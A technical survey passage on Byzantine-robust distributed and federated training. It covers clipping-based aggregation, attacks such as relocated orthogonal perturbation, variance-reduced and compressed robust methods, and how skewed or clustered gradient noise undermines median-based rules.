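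Momentum changes the appropriate clipping radius. When workers send running averages, Karimireddy and colleagues multiply the radius τ by a, which reduces the default from 100 to 1 at a = 0.01. The noise in these averages shrinks only to about 0.07σ, so the clipping becomes about seven times tighter relative to the noise.

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, found that the clipping radius τ matters a great deal when workers have different data. At τ = 0.1 and a = 0.01, training could fail even without attackers. With one worker out of 25 training on wrong labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.9% at τ = 0.1 and 84.8% at τ = 1. They also saw more divergence at radii of 10 and above. A small radius probably causes problems because the aggregate can move by at most τ per round, which may be too slow to follow the honest workers.

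### Attackers who aim at the centre

An attacker who knows the learning rate γ can recover the clipping centre, which is the previous round's aggregate, from two successive parameter vectors as (x_{t−1} − x_t)/γ. Özfatura and colleagues used this to build an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP).

1. The attackers recover the last aggregate.
2. They take a vector with 1 in every coordinate and remove the part that points along a target, which is 90% last aggregate and 10% current honest average. What remains is perpendicular to the target.
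3. They scale the remainder to length 1, add it to the last aggregate and all send the result.

With τ = 1, this message lies exactly on the clipping radius, so the server does not shrink it. Clipping depends only on a message's distance from the centre, not its direction. Earlier attacks started from the current honest average, so after the server clipped their messages, part of what remained still moved the result towards that average.

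The attack's effect also builds up over time. Momentum makes the aggregate change slowly, so the perpendicular direction hardly changes between rounds, and each shifted result becomes the next centre. If the honest messages stay within the radius, five attackers out of 25 workers can hold the aggregate 0.25τ from the honest average, by the same balance as in the ten-worker example. The shift can be larger if the server clips honest messages too.

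The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, the same data distribution for all of them, τ = 1 and a = 0.01.

| Byzantine workers | ROP | Small-shift attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (4%) | 85.1% | 86.7% |
| 2 (8%) | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| 3 (12%) | 65.9% | 85.9% |
| 5 (20%) | 48.9% | 84.6% |
| 7 (28%) | 45.8% | 80.0% |

The *Fall of Empires* attack with five Byzantine workers left accuracy at 85.8%, so the two older attacks had made centered clipping look much safer than it was. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ROP reduced accuracy to 19.2%, compared with 59.0% under the small-shift attack. The damage was modest when 4% or 8% of workers were Byzantine, the two shares within the proved tolerance, but grew quickly at higher shares. Without momentum, a single attacker reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 60.4%.

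ROP also hurt rules that have no centre. With five attackers and a = 0.01, the trimmed mean reached 65.9% and the geometric median 52.6%, both better than centered clipping at τ = 1. The attack was also effective when it used only the last aggregate as its target, so the attackers did not need to see honest gradients.

Checking the angle between each message and the last aggregate would not have detected the false messages. Özfatura and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At τ = 1 and a = 0.01, similarity to the last aggregate averaged 0.27 for the false messages and 0.04 for the average of the honest messages.

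Their fix, sequential centered clipping, makes the centre harder to predict. The server sorts workers by cosine similarity to the last aggregate, divides them into clusters, and forms small buckets by drawing one worker at random from each cluster. It clips the first bucket's average around the last aggregate, uses the result as the centre for the second bucket, and continues through the rest. Colluding attackers send similar messages, so they tend to land in the same cluster and therefore in different buckets. They also cannot tell which centre the server will use for their bucket.

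Özfatura and colleagues report accuracy close to the level without attackers when a = 0.1. They acknowledge that attackers who imitate the current honest average can end up in several clusters, so one bucket may contain more than one of them. The printed algorithm also lets a bucket's average replace the current centre completely if it lies within τ of that centre, so earlier buckets have no effect on the result. With buckets of three workers, the final aggregate could then average the noise over only three messages. The tests used ROP and older attacks, none designed against the new rule.

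### Clipping without a trusted server

Gorbunov and colleagues use centered clipping for volunteers who pool their computers over the internet, with no server that everyone trusts. The participants, called peers, all have the same public dataset. Each peer splits its gradient into n parts and sends one part to each peer. Peer j combines the j-th parts from all peers by centered clipping and sends the result back to all of them. This spreads the work evenly, and each peer sends about as much data as in ordinary distributed training.

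A dishonest peer can now send a false gradient or return a false aggregate. Checking an aggregate directly would require every peer to receive every gradient. Instead, the peers use the fact that the clipped differences from a correct aggregate add up to zero. They draw a random direction together, and each publishes the inner product of that direction with its own clipped difference. If the aggregate is correct, these numbers also add up to zero. Each peer must publish a digital fingerprint of its aggregate before the draw, since otherwise it could choose an error perpendicular to the random direction, which the check would miss.

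After each step, the peers also choose a few validators at random to catch false gradients, as well as false numbers in the first check. A validator recomputes another peer's gradient from the public data and a known random seed. If it reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two peers was wrong. Unlike SafeguardSGD, this method does not ban an honest worker for unusually noisy gradients, but it cannot be used when workers keep their data private.

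Clipping limits the damage until the validators catch the attackers. Gorbunov and colleagues state that b attackers can move the output by at most τb/n. This bound holds for one iteration from a fixed centre, but their method repeats the clipping until it converges. In the example with ten workers, the converged result is 0.222 too high, slightly more than the bound of 0.2.

They repeat the clipping because stopping early could significantly reduce the final model's quality. This conflicts with the earlier finding that one iteration is enough. The results may differ because their peers send raw gradients, which vary more from round to round than running averages do, making the previous result a poorer centre for clipping.

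In the main test, 16 peers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until they were banned, usually within 150 steps. With τ = 1, which clipped almost half of the gradient parts in normal training, training recovered from every attack except the small-shift attack with one validator per step, and from all of them with two validators, which used one eighth of the computing power. The original centered clipping and the two medians failed against most of the attacks, though seven attackers out of 16 is far more than the theory of centered clipping covers. Without attackers, the new method's final accuracy was 0.6% lower than plain averaging's at τ = 1 and 0.1% higher at τ = 10.

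Bans also improve the bound on the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient of length ε. For centered clipping with worker momentum, the Byzantine term in that bound grows like δσ²/ε⁴. With validators, it grows only like 1/ε², because each attacker is expected to cheat only a limited number of times before being banned. For small enough ε, the Byzantine term becomes smaller than the term from ordinary gradient noise. The proof assumes somewhat lighter tails than finite variance guarantees, with the chance of an error more than u times its typical size below 1/u⁴ rather than 1/u². A variant in which peers also clip their own gradients allows heavier tails.

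Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines, seven of them malicious, with one validator per step. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it would have if training had restarted. Stronger clipping sped up the recovery. They did not test the small-shift and *Fall of Empires* attacks here, because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step to coordinate them.

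## Using old gradients to correct new ones

A worker canusefully average its gradients for only a limited time because the older ones become outdated. Variance reduction, a family of techniques from ordinary optimisation, removes much of that limit. The worker computes the gradient of the same data sample at the old and the new parameters, then adds the difference to a stored estimate. Most of the noise comes from the choice of sample, so it appears in both gradients and cancels in the difference.

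### One corrected step

Let g_t(x) be the gradient at x of the mini-batch that a worker draws in round t. Karimireddy and colleagues gave each honest worker an update that Cutkosky and Orabona had introduced for ordinary training in 2019, called momentum-based variance reduction:

d_t = a·g_t(x_t) + (1 − a)·[d_{t−1} + g_t(x_t) − g_t(x_{t−1})]

The worker sends d_t, and the server applies a robust aggregation rule as before. Without the difference g_t(x_t) − g_t(x_{t−1}), d_t is ordinary worker momentum. The correction requires a second gradient computation in every round.

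Suppose the loss is f(x) = x²/2, so the true gradient at x is x. The server has just moved the parameter from 2 to 1.9, the worker's stored estimate is 2.05, and a = 0.1. The worker draws a sample whose gradient at x is 1.2x + 0.6, or 3.00 at the old parameter and 2.88 at the new one.

- Ordinary momentum gives 0.9 × 2.05 + 0.1 × 2.88 = 2.133, an error of 0.233.
- The corrected update adds 0.9 × (2.88 − 3.00) = −0.108 and gives 2.025, an error of 0.125.

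The sample's gradient at 1.9 is wrong by 0.98, but the change in it, −0.12, is close to the true change of −0.10.

The advantage grows over many rounds. If the parameter keeps moving by 0.1 per round in the same direction, the error from outdated gradients in ordinary momentum builds up to 0.9. The corrected update instead has small random errors that partly cancel. If the samples' slopes typically differ from the average slope of 1 by 0.2, as the slope of 1.2 does here, these errors build up to only about 0.04.

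### From T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3)

Smaller errors from outdated gradients allow longer averages. With ordinary momentum, the weight a must be at least of order Lγ. With the correction it can be of order L²γ², which is far smaller when the learning rate γ is small. In the bound for ordinary momentum, F_0/(γT) + Lγσ²(1/n + cδ), the second part then becomes, up to constants,

L²γ²σ²(1/n + cδ)

The best γ is now proportional to T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/2), and the whole bound falls as T^(−2/3). Reducing the gradient to a tenth of its length therefore takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000.

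This rate also requires low noise in a worker's first message, because that noise fades slowly. Its average squared size over the run is about 1/(2aT) of its initial value. With a = T^(−2/3) and a million rounds, that is 0.5%, well above the 0.01% expected from a T^(−2/3) rate. A first mini-batch about 100 times larger than the others would fix this, as would a weight that starts high and falls gradually. Karimireddy and colleagues mention neither in their theorem, and they test only ordinary momentum in their main experiments.

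The faster rate also requires individual samples to be well behaved:

E‖g_t(x) − g_t(y)‖² ≤ L²‖x − y‖²

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this condition is stronger than smoothness of the average loss. Suppose each sample is a number z drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, with loss |x − z|. The average loss, (1 + x²)/2, is smooth, but each sample's gradient jumps from −1 to 1 when x passes z. Moving x by 0.01 flips 0.5% of the gradients, so the mean squared change is 0.02. With L = 1, the condition allows at most 0.0001. Smaller steps exceed the limit by a larger factor, because the mean squared change shrinks in proportion to the step, while the limit shrinks in proportion to the step squared. Neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have similar kinks.

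### Byrd-SAGA

The first Byzantine-robust method to use variance reduction was Byrd-SAGA, which Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*. Each worker stores a gradient for every sample it holds, which requires one full pass over its data at the start. In each later round, it picks one sample at random and sends

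new gradient of the sample − stored gradient of the sample + average of all stored gradients

The worker then replaces the stored gradient with the new one. The server takes the geometric median of the messages. As training converges, the stored gradients approach the current ones and the noise in honest workers' messages shrinks.

For strongly convex losses, Wu and colleagues proved that the parameters approach the minimum exponentially fast, up to an error that depends on differences between workers' data but not on σ². If all workers hold the same data, that error is zero even under attack. For robust SGD with a constant learning rate, their bound includes a term proportional to σ².

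The theorem guarantees only very slow convergence, though. For example, if each worker has 1,000 samples, a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, and the loss curves ten times more sharply in some directions than in others, the guaranteed rate is about 4.8 billion rounds to cut the squared error by a factor of 2.7, even at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the proof technique. The analysis of SAGA, the underlying method, relies on unbiased gradient estimates, but the geometric median is biased even without attackers.

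Wu and colleagues also trained a small neural network, a case their theorem does not cover, on MNIST with 50 honest workers and 20 Byzantine ones. The table shows accuracy with the geometric median.

| Attack | SGD, 1 sample per round | Byrd-SAGA | SGD, 50 samples per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| Random noise around the honest average | 92.5% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| −3 times the honest average | 0.03% | 86.4% | 90.3% |
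| Values that make all messages sum to zero | 26.2% | 92.4% | 81.5% |

Byrd-SAGA clearly improves on SGD with the same number of new gradients per round, but its comparison with larger batches is less clear. The last attack amounts to sending −2.5 times the honest average, which is almost the same as the attack above it, yet the methods rank in opposite orders under the two attacks. None of the attacks was the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues.

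Storage is the main practical obstacle. If 25 workers share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and train a network with 11 million parameters, each worker has to store 22 billion numbers, or about 88 gigabytes.

### Byz-VR-MARINA

Gorbunov and colleagues' method, Byz-VR-MARINA, avoids the table of gradients by occasionally computing a full gradient. One round works as follows.

1. The server draws a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. It sends the result to the workers with its last aggregate ĝ.
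2. Every worker updates its copy of the parameters with ĝ and keeps the old copy.
3. On heads, each honest worker computes the gradient over its whole dataset and sends it.
4. On tails, it draws a mini-batch, computes the difference between that batch's gradients at the new and old parameters, and sends the difference. The server adds ĝ to it.
5. The server applies a robust rule to the n resulting vectors to get the next ĝ.

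If all workers hold the same data, honest messages after heads are identical, so attackers cannot disguise false messages as noise. After tails, honest messages differ only by an amount that shrinks as the last step gets shorter.

An operator can set p to the batch size divided by the number of samples per worker. With batches of 32 and 2,000 samples, workers compute a full gradient about once in 62 rounds, which adds an average of 32 sample gradients per round. After T rounds the expected squared gradient is at most of order

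1/(γT) + cδζ²/p

The first part falls as 1/T, which is faster than T^(−2/3). The second part comes from differences between workers' data, and dividing by p makes it about 62 times larger in this example. The proof does not assume bounded gradient variance, but it does assume a bound on how much gradient differences vary between samples and between workers.

In theory, the error falls exponentially for strongly convex losses and some others if workers share the same data. Gorbunov and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, using four honest workers and one Byzantine worker that all had the full dataset. Byz-VR-MARINA converged exponentially under every attack they tried, including small shifts, while none of the other methods reached that rate. This supports the theory in its most favourable setting, a strongly convex loss with shared data.

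### Data that workers see only once

These methods differ in how much they rely on seeing a sample again. Byrd-SAGA benefits from a stored gradient only when its sample is drawn again, so it doesn't help in a single pass over the data. Byz-VR-MARINA needs a fixed dataset to compute its full gradients. With streaming data, a large batch could replace the full gradient, but some noise would remain.

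Momentum-based variance reduction works on streaming data, because the worker only has to keep each mini-batch long enough to compute its gradient at two sets of parameters. Random augmentation, which crops or flips images differently each time, is a greater danger. The worker has to use the same crop in both evaluations, because otherwise the noise doesn't cancel and the corrections accumulate it. If all the noise comes from augmentation and a = 0.1, drawing a new crop for the second evaluation gives the estimate 9.5 times the variance of a single gradient, whereas ordinary momentum would reduce the variance to 1/19 of a single gradient's. Byrd-SAGA has a similar problem even with careful programming, because its stored gradient was computed on an earlier crop.

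### Noise from compressed messages

Workers often compress gradients to save bandwidth. In random sparsification, a worker sends only k of the gradient's d coordinates, chosen at random, and the server multiplies them by d/k so that the result equals the full gradient on average. The expected squared error is (d/k − 1) times the squared length of the gradient. Sending 10% of the coordinates therefore produces an error about three times as long as the gradient, even if the worker computed that gradient exactly.

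This noise makes malicious gradients harder to distinguish from honest ones, and it can make a robust rule fail even without attackers. If every worker picks its own 10% of coordinates, about 90% of the values the server receives for any coordinate are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is almost always zero.

One remedy is to compress only changes. *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Byz-DASHA-PAGE. Each worker keeps an estimate h of its own gradient, which it updates with mini-batch differences and occasionally replaces with a full gradient. The worker and server also share a second estimate, s, built from the compressed messages. In each round, the worker compresses the change in h plus a small correction for the gap between h and s, and both add the result to s. The server then applies a robust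 rule to the workers' s estimates. As training converges, the changes shrink and so does the compression error.

Byz-VR-MARINA can also compress its differences, but it sends full gradients uncompressed. Its workers build each new estimate on the server's last aggregate, which contains whatever the attackers added. Rammal and colleagues let each worker build on its own estimate instead, so the term for differing data is no longer divided by p.

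Byz-DASHA-PAGE keeps the 1/T rate under similar assumptions, with a better constant. In an example with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, each worker has 2,000 samples, uses batches of 32 and sends 10% of coordinates. With c = 1 and other constants left out, the formulas of Rammal and colleagues give about 8/ε² rounds to reach a gradient of length ε, compared with 95/ε² for Byz-VR-MARINA. In their logistic regression tests with 16 workers, three of them Byzantine, Byz-DASHA-PAGE converged faster under all four attacks.

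### RoSDHB

Another remedy is to make every worker send the same coordinates of its gradient. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2026) does this in RoSDHB, where the server picks one random set of coordinates per round for all workers. Honest workers with equal gradients then send equal messages, so compression no longer makes their messages differ. The server keeps a running average for each worker and applies a robust rule to these averages. The averaging is ordinary momentum, computed on the server so that it also smooths the compression noise.

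The theorem requires only a smooth average loss and a limit on how much workers' gradients differ, but it assumes that workers compute full gradients in every round. The bound falls as (d/k)/T, so sending a tenth of the coordinates can take ten times as many rounds, and the theorem then does not guarantee any saving in total communication. At that compression level, the theorem's learning rate is at most 1/(232,000L), and the corresponding averages span about 19,000 rounds. The experiments ran for 250 or 300 rounds with tuned learning rates, so they do not test the theorem's settings.

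Those experiments used ten honest workers and a trimmed mean. With one or three attackers using the *Fall of Empires* attack, Gupta and colleagues report these results:

| Test | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, at most 10% of coordinates sent | Over 92.5% | About 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 | Over 70% | About 44% |
| MNIST, 10% of coordinates, very different data on each worker | 93.7% | 71.9% |

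RoSDHB also needed less than a quarter of the rounds to reach given accuracies on MNIST when workers sent 10% of coordinates. It was 2.3 times faster on CIFAR-10 when they sent half. That test used mini-batches of 128, which the theorem does not cover.

The comparison may be unfair to Byz-DASHA-PAGE. In the paper's description of this method, the server aggregates the compressed changes themselves, whereas in the original it aggregates the estimates built from them. This may be only a misprint, since the main text says that the server stores those estimates, but if the code followed the description, Byz-DASHA-PAGE was at a serious disadvantage.

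### Byz-DM21

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) combines compression with ordinary mini-batches. In its method, Byz-DM21, each worker takes a running average of its gradients and then a running average of that average. The worker compresses the difference between this second average and an estimate that the server also holds, usually by sending only the largest coordinates. Whatever the compression leaves out remains in the difference, so the worker can send it later. This technique is called error feedback.

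Li and colleagues show that averaging twice roughly halves the noise variance for small a. But it also doubles the average age of the gradients. At a = 0.1, that age is 18 rounds and the variance is 0.0264σ². A longer single average with the same average age has a variance of 0.0270σ², so averaging twice lowers the variance by only about 2% in comparison. It helps compression more clearly, because the doubly averaged vector changes more smoothly and there is less to send in each round.

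A second version, Byz-VR-DM21, replaces the first average with the corrected update from the start of this section. This improves the rate from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3), but requires every sample's loss to be smooth. Li and colleagues call both versions batch-free, but the algorithm takes an initial batch size as an input, and Byz-VR-DM21 has the same problem with first-round noise as the uncompressed method.

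| Method | Full gradients or large batches | Main requirements | Fall in the squared-gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum-based variance reduction | Large first batch, or a gradually falling weight | Finite variance, smooth sample losses | T^(−2/3) |
| Byrd-SAGA | One full gradient at the start | Fixed dataset, strong convexity | Exponential |
| Byz-VR-MARINA, Byz-DASHA-PAGE | Occasional full gradients | Fixed dataset, limited variation in gradient differences | 1/T |
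| RoSDHB | Full gradients in every round (theorem only) | Smooth average loss | 1/T |
| Byz-DM21 | Neither | Finite variance, smooth worker losses | T^(−1/2) |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | Large first batch | Finite variance, smooth sample losses | T^(−2/3) |

The last column counts rounds, although a round with full gradients can take far more computation than one with mini-batches. All these bounds leave some error that depends on how much the workers' data differ. Computing occasional full gradients also requires workers to be available when the server requests them. Phones are often unavailable, although some versions of these methods work with sampled clients.

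The printed theorem for Byz-DM21 contains a noise term of 28aσ² that does not shrink as workers are added. Li and colleagues remark that the method gets faster with more workers when there are no attackers, but that does not follow from this bound.

The main experiment used logistic regression with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21 both reduced the loss faster than three other methods under four attacks, and Byz-VR-DM21 was the faster of the two. Two of the other methods sent random coordinates instead of the largest ones, so part of the difference may come from the type of compression. The third, Byz-EF21-SGDM, also sent the largest coordinates but averaged only once, so it is the fairest comparison for Byz-DM21.

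## Skewed and clustered noise

The methods described so far reduce the noise in honest workers' messages. The shape of that noise also matters, because training needs the mean of the messages, while the median and similar rules estimate a centre that can differ from the mean. When it does, these rules can give the server a poor estimate of the mean even if every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this with three examples in which all workers sample from the same data.

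### Three failures with no attacker

Suppose the true gradient is zero and each worker's noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With an odd number of workers, the median is always +1 or −1, and so is Krum's output. The average of 101 messages is typically about 0.1 from zero, but the median is off by 1 however many workers there are. This error is positive as often as negative, so it doesn't by itself stop training from converging, but with either rule, 101 workers give no better a gradient than one.

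Clustered noise also helps attackers. If ten of the 101 workers are Byzantine and always send +1, the median is +1 in about 85% of rounds, an average shift of 0.7. The same ten messages would shift the mean by only 0.1.

The density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1 has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. It causes a lasting bias because adding workers only brings the server's result closer to the median. The gap of 0.24 between the mean and the median is about 0.28 standard deviations, nearly as large as the shift of 0.3 that attackers used in the tests of SafeguardSGD, and it has the same direction in every round. With the loss (μ/2)x² and μ = 0.1, this bias leaves the parameter 2.4 from the minimum and the loss 0.29 too high.

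Other robust rules have a similar bias when they are configured to tolerate attackers. With many workers and δ set to 0.2, the trimmed mean gives 1.30 and Krum gives 1.23. Both approach 1.5 as δ approaches zero, but the median has no δ to set.

The third example is a real training task. Karimireddy and colleagues removed images from MNIST so that each class had half as many as the one before, then shuffled the remaining images and divided them among 16 workers. Each worker used one image per round, without momentum. On average, eight workers per round drew the most common class, four drew the second most common, and four drew one of the other eight.

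The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum reached only 75% accuracy. The two most common classes make up the same share of the test set, which is as imbalanced as the training set. On a test set with equal classes, a model that recognises only two of the ten digits would score about 20%. The three rules probably treat gradients from the other eight classes as outliers. Once the model has learned the two common classes, their images produce gradients close to zero. The other classes still produce large gradients, but only about a quarter of the workers send them.

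The trimmed mean and centered clipping passed this test, but neither was set to resist attackers. The trimmed share equaled δ, which was zero, so the trimmed mean was the plain average. The clipping radius was 100, which probably left most messages unchanged.

### Shapes that rescue the median

If the noise is symmetric around zero, the median's errors cancel on average. For the errors to shrink as workers are added, there must also be honest messages near the centre. Symmetry alone doesn't ensure this, as in the two-valued case, but symmetry with a single peak does. For such noise with variance σ², the median of many workers has a variance of at most about 3σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for the average. A single peak without symmetry helps much less. The mean and median of any distribution can be up to one standard deviation apart, and a single peak lowers this limit only to 0.77 standard deviations.

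Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, assume both properties. In their method, workers send only the sign of each coordinate and the server takes a majority vote. With an odd number of workers, this gives the sign of the coordinate-wise median, as Chen, Chen and colleagues showed in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019). Bernstein and colleagues show how the method can fail without the assumption, using a gradient that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its mean is 4.1, but nine workers in ten vote for a negative sign, and adding workers makes the wrong result more certain. Adding workers improves the vote only if each worker is right more than half the time. Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025) state this condition in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, and symmetric,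 single-peaked noise satisfies it.

Even noise with a favourable shape gives a memoryless rule little protection once the gradient is small. When the true gradient is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the bound used by Bernstein and colleagues guarantees only that a worker gets the sign right 52.9% of the time. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) proves convergence against attackers who see everything if their share is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest worker is right. For p = 52.9%, the limit is about 5.5%.

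Yin and colleagues allow skewed noise if its absolute skewness is at most a constant S. Each worker averages the gradients of B samples, which makes the noise more symmetric. The skew then adds an error of order S/B to the median. As B grows, this error shrinks faster than one worker's noise, which is of order 1/√B. Their bound for the trimmed mean has no separate skewness term, so it is better when workers have few samples, but it requires lighter tails.

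The median's guarantee doesn't cover noise with density 3x⁻⁴, because its third moment is infinite. The guarantee also requires 0.47·S/√B to be below one half, where S is the skewness and B is the number of samples per worker. For a simple linear regression, Yin and colleagues prove that S is at most 480. If S were that large, each worker would need more than 200,000 samples, but the true skewness is probably far smaller.

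### Symmetric noise with infinite variance

If the noise is symmetric, the median is useful even when the variance is infinite. One enormous value can ruin an average, but the median of 2m + 1 draws is enormous only if at least m + 1 of them are enormous in the same direction. If a single draw exceeds t with probability of order t^(−h), the median does so with probability of order t^(−h(m+1)). For Cauchy noise, h is 1, so the median of five draws already has finite variance.

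In *Breaking the Heavy-Tailed Noise Barrier in Stochastic Optimization Problems*, Puchkin, Gorbunov and colleagues (2023) used this to prove a training guarantee. They require m > 3/h, which means nine draws for Cauchy noise. The median is then an unbiased gradient estimate with finite variance, and SGD with clipping converges at the usual rate for finite-variance noise, up to logarithmic factors. Their analysis does not include Byzantine workers.

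Puchkin and colleagues call symmetry "rather restrictive" and also study a weaker condition. Any density p is the sum of a symmetric part, (p(u) + p(−u))/2, and a lopsided remainder, (p(u) − p(−u))/2. The weaker condition allows the symmetric part to have very heavy tails but requires the remainder to have a finite second moment. Their estimator, the smoothed median of means, works in four steps.

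1. Divide the gradients into an odd number of groups of N.
2. Average each group.
3. Add a little Gaussian noise to each average, which the proof needs for technical reasons.
4. Take the coordinate-wise median of the results.

The bias falls in proportion to 1/N. Averaging doesn't narrow pure Cauchy noise, since the average of N draws has the same distribution as one draw. But when the noise also has a skewed part with lighter tails, averaging makes the combined noise more symmetric, and the median can then handle the heavy tails.

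Puchkin and colleagues tested this on a quadratic loss with 50 parameters. With Cauchy noise, the plain median did better because it needed fewer gradients per step. They then replaced 30% of the noise distribution with a skewed one, either exponential or the density 3x⁻⁴ shifted to mean zero. (The printed range for the shifted density starts at −1.5 but should start at −0.5.) The plain median could no longer reach high accuracy, but the median of five averages of two gradients each could. Clipping each gradient before averaging also worked well on skewed noise but was slower.

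### How averaging over time changes the shape

A server that takes the median of workers' running averages also computes a kind of median of means, in which each group is one worker's past rounds. Worker momentum therefore improves the shape of the noise as well as reducing its size.

Exponential noise with mean 1 has a median of 0.69. The average of ten draws has a median of about 0.967, and the average of 100 has a median of about 0.997. For an average of N draws, the gap between the mean and the median is close to 1/(3N), while the standard deviation is 1/√N, so the skew becomes small even relative to the remaining noise. For worker momentum, the median is about 0.977 at a = 0.1 and 0.998 at a = 0.01.

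Two separate peaks can disappear even faster. With a = 0.5, the running average of +1 and −1 noise eventually becomes uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, leaving no gap in the middle.

The repair is slower when higher moments are infinite. When N is large, the gap between mean and median behaves as follows for densities on x ≥ 1 and for exponential noise.

| Density | Infinite moments | Gap for one draw | How the gap falls with N | Increase in N for a gap ten times smaller |
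|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | None | 0.31 | 1/N | 10 times |
| 3x⁻⁴ | Third and above | 0.24 | (log N)/N | Slightly over 10 times |
| 2.5x^(−3.5) | Third and above | 0.35 | N^(−3/4) | About 22 times |
| 1.5x^(−2.5) | Second and above | 1.41 | N^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |

In the last row, one huge draw can dominate the sum, so the average stays skewed however large N becomes. The gap between the average's mean and median shrinks like N^(−1/3), but so does the average's spread, so the gap never becomes small relative to the noise. Finite variance prevents this. It also limits the gap to at most σ/√N, because the mean and median are never more than one standard deviation apart. This is why the convergence proofs for worker momentum need no assumption about symmetry or peaks.

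Rare classes can require averaging over very many rounds. If a parameter's gradient is non-zero only for one class, which makes up a share q of the data, the median across many workers stays at zero until at least half of them have seen that class. This takes about 0.69/q examples per worker. In the imbalanced MNIST test, that is about six examples for the third class but about 710 for the rarest, which at one image per round is almost the whole run of 800 rounds. The test did not include momentum, so it doesn't show how much momentum would have helped.

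Word frequencies are similarly imbalanced. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) uses Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the word ranked 10,000th appears about once in 114,000 words. If a parameter responds only to that word, each worker would need to average over about 79,000 words for the median to reflect it. Only a large mini-batch can supply that many in one round.

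To make noise symmetric, Chen and colleagues add random noise with a single symmetric peak to every message. If the added noise has width b, the expected gap between the median and the mean shrinks like 1/b, but the median's variance grows like b². Making the gap ten times smaller therefore makes the variance a hundred times larger, which slows training and gives attackers more noise to hide in.

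Subtracting one independent noise draw from another also gives symmetric noise, since swapping the two only changes the sign. For example, the difference of two exponential draws has a Laplace distribution. *Sharp High-Probability Rates for Nonlinear SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise via Symmetrization* (2025) uses this idea, and *Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* (2026) has a similar extension for skewed noise. This extension needs an exact gradient at one reference point, which a worker could compute with a full pass over a fixed dataset. It also assumes that the noise distribution does not change with the parameters. The 2025 paper has one method that uses such a gradient and another that doesn't, but the second may leave part of the noise skewed.

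### Skew and clusters in real gradients

Early measurements supported using the median. Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 128 and found that the gradient distributions were nearly symmetric, with a single peak. However, they examined only three of the network's millions of weights, chosen at random, at the start of three epochs. The classes in CIFAR-10 are also equally common, so it lacks the imbalance that caused trouble on MNIST.

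*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) argues that gradient noise looks non-Gaussian in some experiments because the batches are too small. It relies on the Berry–Esseen theorem, by which the distance from a Gaussian shrinks at least as fast as 1/√B for batch size B when the third moment is finite. However, *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2021) found skewed gradient noise in networks with random noise added during training. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) warns that skewness could be large in practice and that moments are hard to estimate from samples.

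How large a batch must be depends on the rarest group that matters. *Your Hypergradient is Skewed* (2026), which studies noise in measurements of a loss function's curvature, gives the skewness of two-valued noise as (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the rarer value. Averaging over B samples divides this skewness by √B. For the rarest class in the imbalanced MNIST test, the skewness is about 32 for one image and 2.8 for a batch of 128, which is still higher than the skewness of 2 for a single draw from an exponential distribution.

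Gradients from language models form groups. *GradientSpace* (2025) clustered the gradients of examples used to train models to follow instructions, and the clusters largely separated code, mathematics, finance and children's stories. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) clustered gradients from CodeLlama-7B for 80,000 coding instructions. In a manual check, 328 of 400 examples matched the main type of task in their cluster.

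These results make it plausible that the MNIST failure could also occur in language models trained with very small batches. But they concern the gradients of single examples, and a clustering algorithm will divide points into groups even when there are no separate clusters. A large, well-mixed batch contains many kinds of example, so the distribution of workers' messages can have a single peak even if the distribution of single-example gradients has several.

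Mixing is impossible when each worker has only its own kind of data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 honest workers and plotted their updates from six of 200 rounds. The densest group of updates lay away from the average. The plots used a method that preserves local neighbourhoods better than overall distances, so they are weak evidence about the size of the gap. Averaging over time would not remove this skew, because it comes from lasting differences between workers.

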